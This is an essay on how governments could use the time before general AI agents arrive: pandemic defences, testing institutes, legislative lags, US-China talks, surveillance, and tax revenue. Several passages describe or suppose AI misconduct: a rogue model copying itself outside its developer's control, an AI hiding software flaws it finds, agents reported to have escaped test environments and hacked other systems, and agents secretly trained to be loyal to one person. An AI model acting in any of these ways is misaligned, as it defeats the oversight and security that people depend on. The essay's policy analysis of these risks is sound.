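Disease surveillance means looking for outbreaks, for example by testing wastewater or patients with unexplained symptoms. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks earlier means health workers face an eighth as many cases. AI can help spot unusual patterns, and Forethought suggests that it could also give each person detailed advice about their risk of exposure. But someone has to collect the samples and run laboratories to test them, and governments have to pay for this even in years without outbreaks.

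Protective equipment works against almost any germ that spreads through the air, so governments can buy it before they know what the threat is. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, a rate at which the stockpile would have lasted a little over a day. Reusable respirators would greatly reduce the number needed, but workers must have them and know how to use them before an outbreak starts.

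Vaccines show most clearly why better AI may not speed up defences much. Moderna finalized the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after publication. Even instant design would have saved only about two days, because most of the time went into trials and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the total to 100 days by preparing designs, trial sites and factories in advance.

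Another approach is to develop vaccines and drugs that work against many germs, such as the universal flu vaccine and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs that Toner mentions. AI could help more here, because the difficult scientific work comes before an outbreak. But in August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services began to end 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which can be developed quickly.

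Defenders' head start on biological threats may already be running out. Toner wrote in 2025 that defenders should start preparing at once for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests had shown that such AI was close. Kapoor and Narayanan, who put more faith in blocking the physical steps of an attack, suggest asking trusted experts to look for gaps in screening and other controls on dangerous materials. That would be a good use of the next few months, since closing a gap in the rules can be much faster than building a vaccine factory.

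### Which defences would also work against a misaligned agent

Some of these measures protect a system from any intruder, while others work only on people.

| Defence | Human misuse | Misaligned general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to models, and filters on users' requests | Helps until attackers get an equivalent model | Little help, because the agent already has the abilities |
| Threat of punishment | Deters some people | Probably little help |
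| Fixed flaws and verified software | Helps | Helps, unless the agent already has legitimate access |
| New cryptography | Helps | Helps if people have installed it everywhere that matters |
| DNA screening | Helps if nearly all suppliers take part | Helps if the agent has to buy DNA and can't tamper with the screening |
| Surveillance, respirators and vaccines | Help | Help against a pandemic, but not against other ways to take power |

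Forethought points out that information security also helps against agents, because it could stop a rogue model from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Bernardi and colleagues include credible threats of punishment among the ways to prevent harmful use, but an AI system has no reason to fear prison.

Demski's worry about AI-built defences also applies here. An agent that finds flaws could hide some of them, though a tool without goals would have no motive to. Companies can reduce the risk by having models from several developers search the same code. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's records had grown to more than 1,600 by November, which suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws. Mathematical proofs are even safer, because a simple program can check them.

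Defenders also lose their head start when the attacker is itself a misaligned frontier model. A criminal usually has to wait for a frontier model to become available, but a misaligned model has its abilities from the day its developer finishes training it. Defenders are then exposed for the entire time it takes to install new defences. Respirators already stockpiled and verified code already deployed could still help on that day, but a plan to use the new model to build them would come too late.

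## Whether governments and institutions can use the time

New cryptography, DNA screening and respirator stockpiles all depend on governments to require, pay for or run them. How quickly governments can act depends on state capacity. Five parts of it matter most for AI: expert staff, procurement (buying goods and services), access to new models, legal authority to inspect them, and decision speed.

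A weakness in one part of an institution's capacity can make the other parts useless. A regulator may have excellent engineers and a legal right to test models, but if buying computing time for the tests takes nine months, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Britain has expert staff but little authority. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical employees and £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that other countries have copied the institute, including Australia, which opened its own centre in 2026.

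The institute can test unreleased models only because companies choose to share them. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Britain had no legal way to insist on it. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of a legal right to access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Companies also don't have to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes plans to change some legislation and improve the response to AI incidents.

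The American equivalent, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has some of Washington's best AI experts but much less money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP, a think tank, argues that even $15 million is too little for the work the government expects of the center.

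The center has also had an unstable year. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director after four days, and the next one resigned within months. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about it. Officials at the center have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News found that some people expect this to bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress inconvenient findings.

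Companies give the center access voluntarily, as in Britain. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May. The center can test open models without such an agreement, and its parent body, NIST, lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a bad test result can't stop the release of a model that anyone can already download.

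Even a good test has little value if nobody has to act on the results. According to Transformer, the center played only a peripheral role when its parent agency, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had far more influence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the center in law. The bill would raise its budget only to $20 million but would make the center harder for a hostile administration to close.

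### The government adoption gap

Governments that want to oversee AI also have to use it, or they may not keep up with companies that do. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector and that the gap will probably grow. Agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems and complicated purchasing rules. Officials who try something new risk blame if it fails and get little reward if it works. By contrast, competitors may drive a company out of business if it doesn't adapt.

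If AI progress speeds up, even a constant delay produces a growing gap. Suppose companies use the newest AI and the government always uses AI that is two years old. If AI doubles in usefulness every two years, the companies' AI is twice as useful as the government's. If it doubles every six months, the companies' AI is 16 times as useful.

Vaintrob thinks a government that adopts AI slowly might fail to understand new dangers or enforce its own laws, and might come to depend on the companies it regulates. Slow adoption now also makes a rush more likely later. After a crisis, an agency that had avoided AI for years might suddenly automate important work, with no time to test the systems and no staff who understood them.

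More recent data support only part of this argument. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports a Gallup survey of American employees from the last quarter of 2025.

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Employer has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

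The gap in personal use between government and the private sector is small, but the comparison makes governments look better than they should, because the private sector has a smaller share of office jobs, where AI is most useful. AI use has also kept growing. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 52 percent of all American workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026, including 30 percent who used it frequently.

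Agencies have found it harder to build AI into their main work than to try it out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 federal uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. But nearly 60 percent of the projects whose stage is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Federal hiring for AI skills has declined. The federal government posted 318 job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It also cut its workforce in early 2025, and recent recruits were among the easiest to dismiss because many were still on probation.

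Procurement is slow partly because agencies start planning their budgets about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, they had to start in the spring of 2025, about six months before coding agents became good enough for many customers. If an agency also wants to survey the public about a new tool, getting permission can take another six to nine months.

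Vaintrob therefore seems right about agencies, but less so about their employees, who can do some tasks faster with a chatbot. A State Department official quoted by Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, estimates that the department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. That is useful, but it doesn't supply the government with people who can examine a frontier model.

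The rush may already have begun in some places. Rudolf Rojas, a technology official at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task. He would let agents do the work and report back, but would give them as few permissions as possible and monitor the networks constantly.

In an ideal non-agentic period, officials would approve each step themselves, but this takes a lot of staff. Ten officials who spend six minutes on each AI recommendation can review 800 in an eight-hour day. If five leave, the agency has to handle half as many cases or leave half of the recommendations unchecked, and the agents of 2026 make the second option much easier.

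Vaintrob suggests preparing for a rush by keeping teams of outside experts on standby and building tools that agencies could adopt quickly. In the online discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap*, one reader objected that these tools would still need approval, a contract and trained users, which is what makes governments slow. This is a good objection, and the best answer is to finish those steps before the crisis. An agency could sign a standby contract, approve the software and hold a yearly exercise, as fire services do.

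### How far AI moves while laws take shape

The dates below compare the main laws and public bodies with the AI of the time.

| Date | Law or public body | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| November 2023 | Britain announces its AI institute | ChatGPT is a year old |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | The first reasoning models arrive a month later |
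| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Companies are rapidly deploying agents |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Coding agents are now good enough for many customers |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | AI leads less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research work a month later |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, and the EU postpones its high-risk duties | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |
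| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | AI leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research work |
| January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect | Unknown |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply | Unknown |
| 2028 | Illinois's yearly audits begin | Unknown |

The European Union took five years and four months to go from a proposal to powers over general-purpose models. The first draft had no specific rules for these models, and legislators added them during negotiations. California took 23 months, counting from February 2024, when a legislator introduced an earlier safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

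A dangerous capability can spread much faster than that. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So if a legislature waits until a frontier model shows a new hacking skill to start work on a law, attackers will almost certainly be able to download a similar model before the law is finished.

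The postponed European duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They will now apply in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is 16 months later than originally planned. If the best models kept improving at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its capabilities index, they would gain about 19 points in those 16 months, more than 70 percent of the gap between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.

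Governments can act much faster when they are frightened. A month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering the AI oversight it had previously rejected. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, eight weeks after the announcement. Carrying out the policy took longer. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

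This suggests that legislatures should pass broad powers early and let regulators fill in the details as AI changes. The European rules are the best example. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission gained the power in August to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

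The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests. If courts agree, the Commission could inspect a model that a company sells but not the more capable one in its laboratory.

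The American state laws rely more on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. The difference matters because attackers started using the PHP flaws days before a fix existed. New York's fines are much smaller than the European ones, at no more than $1 million for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a European fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion.

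Illinois will go furthest in checking what companies disclose. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors will need training before 2028. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's institute to help with this kind of work by supporting private testing firms, many of which could use its free evaluation software, Inspect.

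### Tools for better decisions

AI could also help institutions predict, deliberate, negotiate and check that others keep their promises. Good experimental evidence supports some of these uses, but most of it comes from volunteers rather than people in power.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to different AI assistants and asked them to predict future events. One assistant was designed to follow the methods of successful forecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things had happened before). A control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts of its own.

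The two stronger AI assistants, one good and one overconfident, each made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group's. The good assistant did clearly better than the overconfident one only when the researchers left out one unusual question. So AI can improve forecasts, but a minister can't conclude from better forecasts that the assistant reasons well. New AI capabilities are also harder to forecast than events with many precedents.

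*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known experiment on deliberation. Members of a small group each give a system called the Habermas Machine their written opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement with the most predicted support, the members criticize it, and the first model revises it.

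More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Groups also tended to agree more after the discussion. The human mediators were other participants, though, and professionals might have done better. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

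Some governments have used automated tools to consult the public. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements. About 450 took part in small video groups with automated moderation, and the legislature passed a law that year requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. In 2025, the Scottish government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. Both cases involved real decisions, but these were much easier than deciding whether to halt an AI training run.

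Negotiation tools are further from official use. A team at MIT ran a competition in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Friendly agents generally did better, largely because they reached more agreements. But the agents bargained over made-up goods and, unlike government negotiators, didn't have to satisfy voters or generals.

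A confidential AI mediator might help more. Suppose one country would sign a treaty only if it could inspect at least 60 percent of the other's large computing centres, and the other would open up to 70 percent. Neither wants to reveal its limit. If both disclose their limits to a mediator they trust, it can propose 65 percent without revealing either figure. Forethought adds that AI could search a huge number of possible agreements and identify which coalitions might support each one.

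But each side can gain by lying to the mediator about the worst terms it would accept. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made without an outside subsidy when each side's valuation is private. Better AI can therefore save only the deals that fail for other reasons, such as a lack of time or imagination.

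Checking compliance is more tractable. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the records against what the owner had declared. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden training run, a sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run that uses 1 percent of a country's chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of detection, however many chips the country has.

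This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need sales records and intelligence to find hidden ones. Governments can't yet use such a system to verify limits on AI training, because they haven't agreed on any limits.

None of these tools has to be an agent. In an ideal non-agentic period, a tool could draft a compromise and diplomats would decide whether to accept it. Governments in 2026 could let agents bargain for them, which would be faster but might produce commitments that nobody in government fully understands.

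### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most capable AI, have started to talk about it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account included a call for AI to stay under human control.

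Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would cover much more, but without a text it is hard to say what would violate it.

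An incident channel could still be valuable. If American agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might suspect the US government. American officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help the company stop the agents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important Soviet message took almost half a day to reach Washington in readable form. About eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

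A channel between the United States and China helps only if both governments answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The governments would therefore have to decide in advance what counts as an AI incident, who responds and how soon. They could practise with invented cases, which would reveal problems without exposing secrets. Neither side is likely to use the channel to disclose weaknesses it has found in the other's encryption.

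Binding limits would probably take much longer. Diplomats began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and agreed on a text in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. AI tools might shorten the drafting, but legislatures would still have to approve a treaty and inspectors would still need training. Other countries can start some of this work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is already collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote a global convention on AI safety.

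### Surveillance and small ruling groups

Governments can also use greater capacity against their own citizens. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 175 people. AI could do much of their work very cheaply. A person speaks around 16,000 words a day. If AI can read a million words for 10 cents, reading everything a person says would cost about 58 cents a year. Excluding the cost of microphones, a government could do this for 50 million people for about $29 million a year.

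Surveillance of this kind doesn't require agents, so even an ideal non-agentic period would offer no protection against it. Such a period would offer some protection against people taking power by force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tools leave that check in place because people still have to carry out the orders, but agents that replace them could remove it. Somebody might also secretly train widely used agents to be loyal to one person.

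The danger could come from agencies and companies as well as the head of government. Vaintrob warns that an agency with much better AI than the others could gradually take over their responsibilities, and that companies could shape the systems that governments rely on. Forethought adds that people could use AI to make some choices permanent before they are wise enough to choose well.

Of the AI uses that the US Justice Department reported for 2025, 170 (54 percent) support law enforcement. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use across the government lacked some of the required information about how agencies limit their risks. Agencies can also avoid stricter rules by reclassifying a system. Brookings identified 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half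 of the 32 cases, the agency reasoned that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, but the surveillance powers the government built up after terrorists began using dynamite lasted much longer. If a power over AI expired automatically, legislators would have to decide whether they still needed it.

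Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several parts of government to have access to the most capable AI, so that courts and legislatures can keep up with the executive. Vaintrob would set clear limits on government use, protect people who report violations, and keep the officials who buy AI from a company separate from those who regulate that company.

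These safeguards, like safety testing, need people who understand the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, plans to monitor the government's use of AI and hire AI experts under its strategy for 2027 to 2032 (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). If general agents arrive in 2028, most of that period will come too late. Congress could help by funding the experts in the plan's first year and giving them access to the models that agencies use.

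## Whether the wealth would pay for preparation

Optimists argue that the wealth from AI will pay for experts, respirators and safety research. Faster growth would raise tax revenue without higher rates, and founders and investors would have more to give away. A richer society could more easily give up some growth for safety. Rivals would also have more to gain from an agreement, as in Drexler's example of two countries sharing a thousandfold increase in resources.

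The US federal government collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If AI raised that revenue by 5 percent, the government would have another $270 billion a year. The 3.5 billion respirators that a severe pandemic might require would cost $3.5 billion at a dollar each, or a little over 1 percent of the extra money.

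But the government could already afford the respirators. It spent $7.40 trillion in the same year. Even the higher estimate of the American AI testing center's budget, $15 million, equals about one minute of that spending. A government that spends so little on AI testing now won't necessarily spend much more when it is richer.

Other claims on the money are also large. The deficit was $1.99 trillion, and servicing the debt took a quarter of all receipts. In August, the House Budget Committee credited the Republican tax law of 2025 with a $50 billion increase in the official estimate of non-tariff revenue (*New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill*, 2026). Whatever caused the increase, it would cover only 2.5 percent of the deficit.

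Fast growth could also make the debt more expensive, because companies that expect high returns borrow more, which pushes up interest rates. The government owes roughly $32 trillion to outside investors. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, it would eventually pay about $320 billion more in interest each year, which exceeds the $270 billion in the first example.

### How far governments depend on wages

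The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes the average sources of its members' tax revenue. These are the shares for 2023, from the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025):

| Source | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value-added tax | 20.5% |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8% |
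| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% |
| Other taxes | 2.5% |

The first two add up to almost half, and both come mostly from work. Wages and salaries provided most of the personal income tax in all 29 countries that supplied a breakdown. In 2025, tax took 35.1 percent of the cost of employing an average single worker, the highest figure since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

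The US federal government depends even more on taxing wages. In the first eight months of the 2026 fiscal year, money withheld from paychecks made up 69 percent of federal receipts and corporate income tax made up 6 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

Suppose an economy has an income of $1,000 billion, of which workers receive 60 percent and owners of capital 40 percent. The government taxes wages at 35 percent and capital income at 15 percent. AI then reduces the workers' share to 40 percent.

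| | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $600 billion | $400 billion | $270 billion |
| After the shift, with no growth | $400 billion | $600 billion | $230 billion |
| After the shift, with 20 percent growth | $480 billion | $720 billion | $276 billion |
| After the shift, with 50 percent growth | $600 billion | $900 billion | $345 billion |

The economy has to grow by about 17 percent to bring revenue back to $270 billion. That takes roughly eight years at 2 percent a year, but less than two years at 10 percent. Even with 20 percent growth, wages are $120 billion lower than before. Replacing half of that loss would cost the government $60 billion, but it would have only $6 billion in extra revenue. With 50 percent growth, total wages recover and the government has $75 billion more to spend.

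The hopeful argument therefore works if growth is fast enough, but it can fail in a transition where AI replaces workers before output grows much. This could happen even in an ideal non-agentic period, because tools can also reduce the number of workers a company needs. The example leaves out consumption taxes, which would reduce the loss if owners spent their gains but not if they reinvested them.

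American wages haven't yet shown this pattern. Withheld taxes rose by 4 percent in those eight months, which CBO attributes to rising wages and salaries. But corporate tax receipts fell by 30 percent even though corporate income rose, because the 2025 law let companies deduct more of what they invest. After ten months, receipts were still down 23 percent, or $89 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that spend heavily on data centres can benefit from such deductions, so a boom in AI investment may add little to corporate tax revenue for some years.

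Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax provided 17.3 percent of tax revenue on average across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3 percent in 2000. But corporate tax revenue is unstable. Norway's fell by 2.2 percent of national output in 2024, according to the OECD. A safety programme that depended on such a tax could lose its funding partway through.

### Taxing an economy with less work

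*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what governments could tax instead. It defines transformative AI more strictly, as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, and divides the change into two stages. In the first, work becomes less important but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

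They derive a limit on how much governments can raise by taxing work. If capital receives a share α of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to taxes, the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε at 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income. It falls to 18 percent when capital receives 80 percent, and reaching it would require a tax rate of 91 percent. OECD countries now collect 34.1 percent of output from all taxes combined, a record that the OECD (2025) attributes to higher labour taxes. Korinek and Lockwood point out that output might grow enough for labour taxes to still raise more money in absolute terms.

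They recommend taxing consumption in the first stage. In their model, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 percent, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money when the person earned or inherited it. Saving is still worthwhile because the tax rate is the same whether the person spends now or later.

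A government could apply this to AI by taxing consumer subscriptions but exempting business use. If 100 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 20 percent tax would raise $4.8 billion a year. A tax on chips or robots would discourage companies from investing in equipment that makes the economy more productive, so Korinek and Lockwood give such taxes only a supporting role in the first stage.

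That conclusion concerns revenue and explicitly excludes the use of taxes to reduce AI's dangers. If more computing power brings general agents closer before anyone is ready, the tax could be worth adopting because it discourages investment in computing power. It could then also pay for safety research and slow capabilities research slightly, although companies might move their data centres to a country without the tax.

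In the second stage, a tax on human consumption would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and the best rate rises to about 11 percent when people are less willing to shift consumption over time and AI capital grows quickly. This stage assumes AI agents with purposes of their own, so it would not arise in a period when AI systems are only tools.

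Governments have made changes on this scale before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the modern income tax and value-added tax among earlier responses to major economic shifts, but notes that such responses sometimes came late. Most rich countries could raise the rate of their existing value-added tax, but the United States has no national one, and the Treasury would have to build the system to collect it. A tax that starts to raise money in 2030 can't pay for the preparation if general agents arrive in 2028.

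### Where the AI money is

Most of the money AI has attracted so far is in private hands. Casper and colleagues' estimate of AI investment in 2026 implies at least roughly $500 billion, the yearly output of the world's thirtieth-largest economy. The money available for preparation looks tiny in comparison:

| Spending or commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 | Roughly $500 billion or more |
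| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year |
| The American testing center | $10–15 million a year |
| Canada's and Germany's commitment to LawZero | Up to C$300 million in total |
| Anthropic's June credits for securing open-source software | $35 million |

The two public institutes together spend about $100 million a year, or one dollar for every $5,000 of AI investment. The comparison leaves out safety research inside AI companies, for which there are no reliable public totals. Companies also differ in what they count as safety research. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files, for example, is both a safety measure and part of the product.

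AI companies can attract investment and grow their revenues fast, as they have done, without making a profit, because they also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. OpenAI projected in 2025 that it would keep spending more cash than it earned for several years. A company in this position has little profit for a government to tax, and its investors may expect it to put any spare money into the next model.

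Philanthropy could increase funding for preparation faster. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, but didn't say how it would divide the money. If a fifth went to resilience over ten years, resilience would receive $500 million a year, about five times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes.

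Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This is the best evidence for the hopeful argument, because an AI boom gives people who care about safety more to donate. But promised shares can pay for preparation only once someone sells them, and their value depends on the success of AI companies. A foundation that holds such shares would lose money if governments halted AI development, even if a halt were the best way to achieve its aims. Selling some of the shares early would reduce this conflict of interest and provide money while there is still time to use it.

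Money can now buy research more directly than before. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers cost $4 an hour, so $1 billion would pay for 250 million hours of their work. If a person needed ten minutes to check every 100 hours of it, the checking would occupy about 200 full-time reviewers for a year. Hiring that many good reviewers could be harder than finding the money.

### The intelligence curse

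Tax revenue can also affect whom a government has reason to serve. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states which no longer depend on their people's labour will lose the incentive to invest in them. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Modern states live mainly on what their people produce, so they gain from schools, courts, roads and the freedom to start businesses.
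2. AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people, starting with entry-level office jobs and moving up.
3. States will then get their money from AI companies and the owners of land, energy and computing power.
4. People who produce little of value will have little bargaining power, because they can't threaten to stop working or to leave for a competitor.
5. States that spend heavily on such people anyway will fall behind rivals that spend the money on AI.

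The link between taxes and public spending is looser than this suggests. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people, accounted for 36 percent of federal spending in the first eight months of fiscal 2026. Retired people pay relatively little tax on work, but they vote. Drago and Laine would probably reply that democracy grew strong because states needed productive citizens and soldiers. That may be true, but institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and a few decades could be enough time to set up a better way of sharing the wealth.

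The premise about work depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI had only crystallized skill, people would still be needed for unfamiliar work, and states would have a reason to educate them for it. Drago and Laine's full argument therefore fits a period with general agents better than a preparation period. A weaker version could still apply during preparation, since a government that got a third of its revenue from a few AI companies might hesitate to regulate them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and strengthened the technology industry's interest in influencing its regulators.

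Competition between states also weakens the hope that abundance will lead to agreement. Drago and Laine observe that geopolitical tensions have risen even though the world is richer than ever. A government that fears its rival may spend the extra money on weapons and larger data centres.

### Oil states that did well and badly

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A ruler who can sell oil needs a productive population less. But Drago and Laine also quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows enormous differences among oil states.

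Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been poor dictatorships in the 1970s and had kept the same rulers since. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president controlled the oil money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

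Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the ruler. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion and had good reason to win people over with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this pressure would work with advanced AI, because a state with automated surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt. A ruler who had used welfare to keep the peace could also end it once the danger had passed.

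Norway's escape from the resource curse is more reassuring. It was already a stable democracy with honest, competent officials when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Saudi Arabia is taking a third route, diversification, which Drago and Laine link to its attempts to reform the treatment of women. They think AI would give states less reason to diversify because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out.

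Scholars disagree about how strong the curse is. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Others replied that the harm appeared mainly after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries. If they are right, the harm depends greatly on who receives the income.

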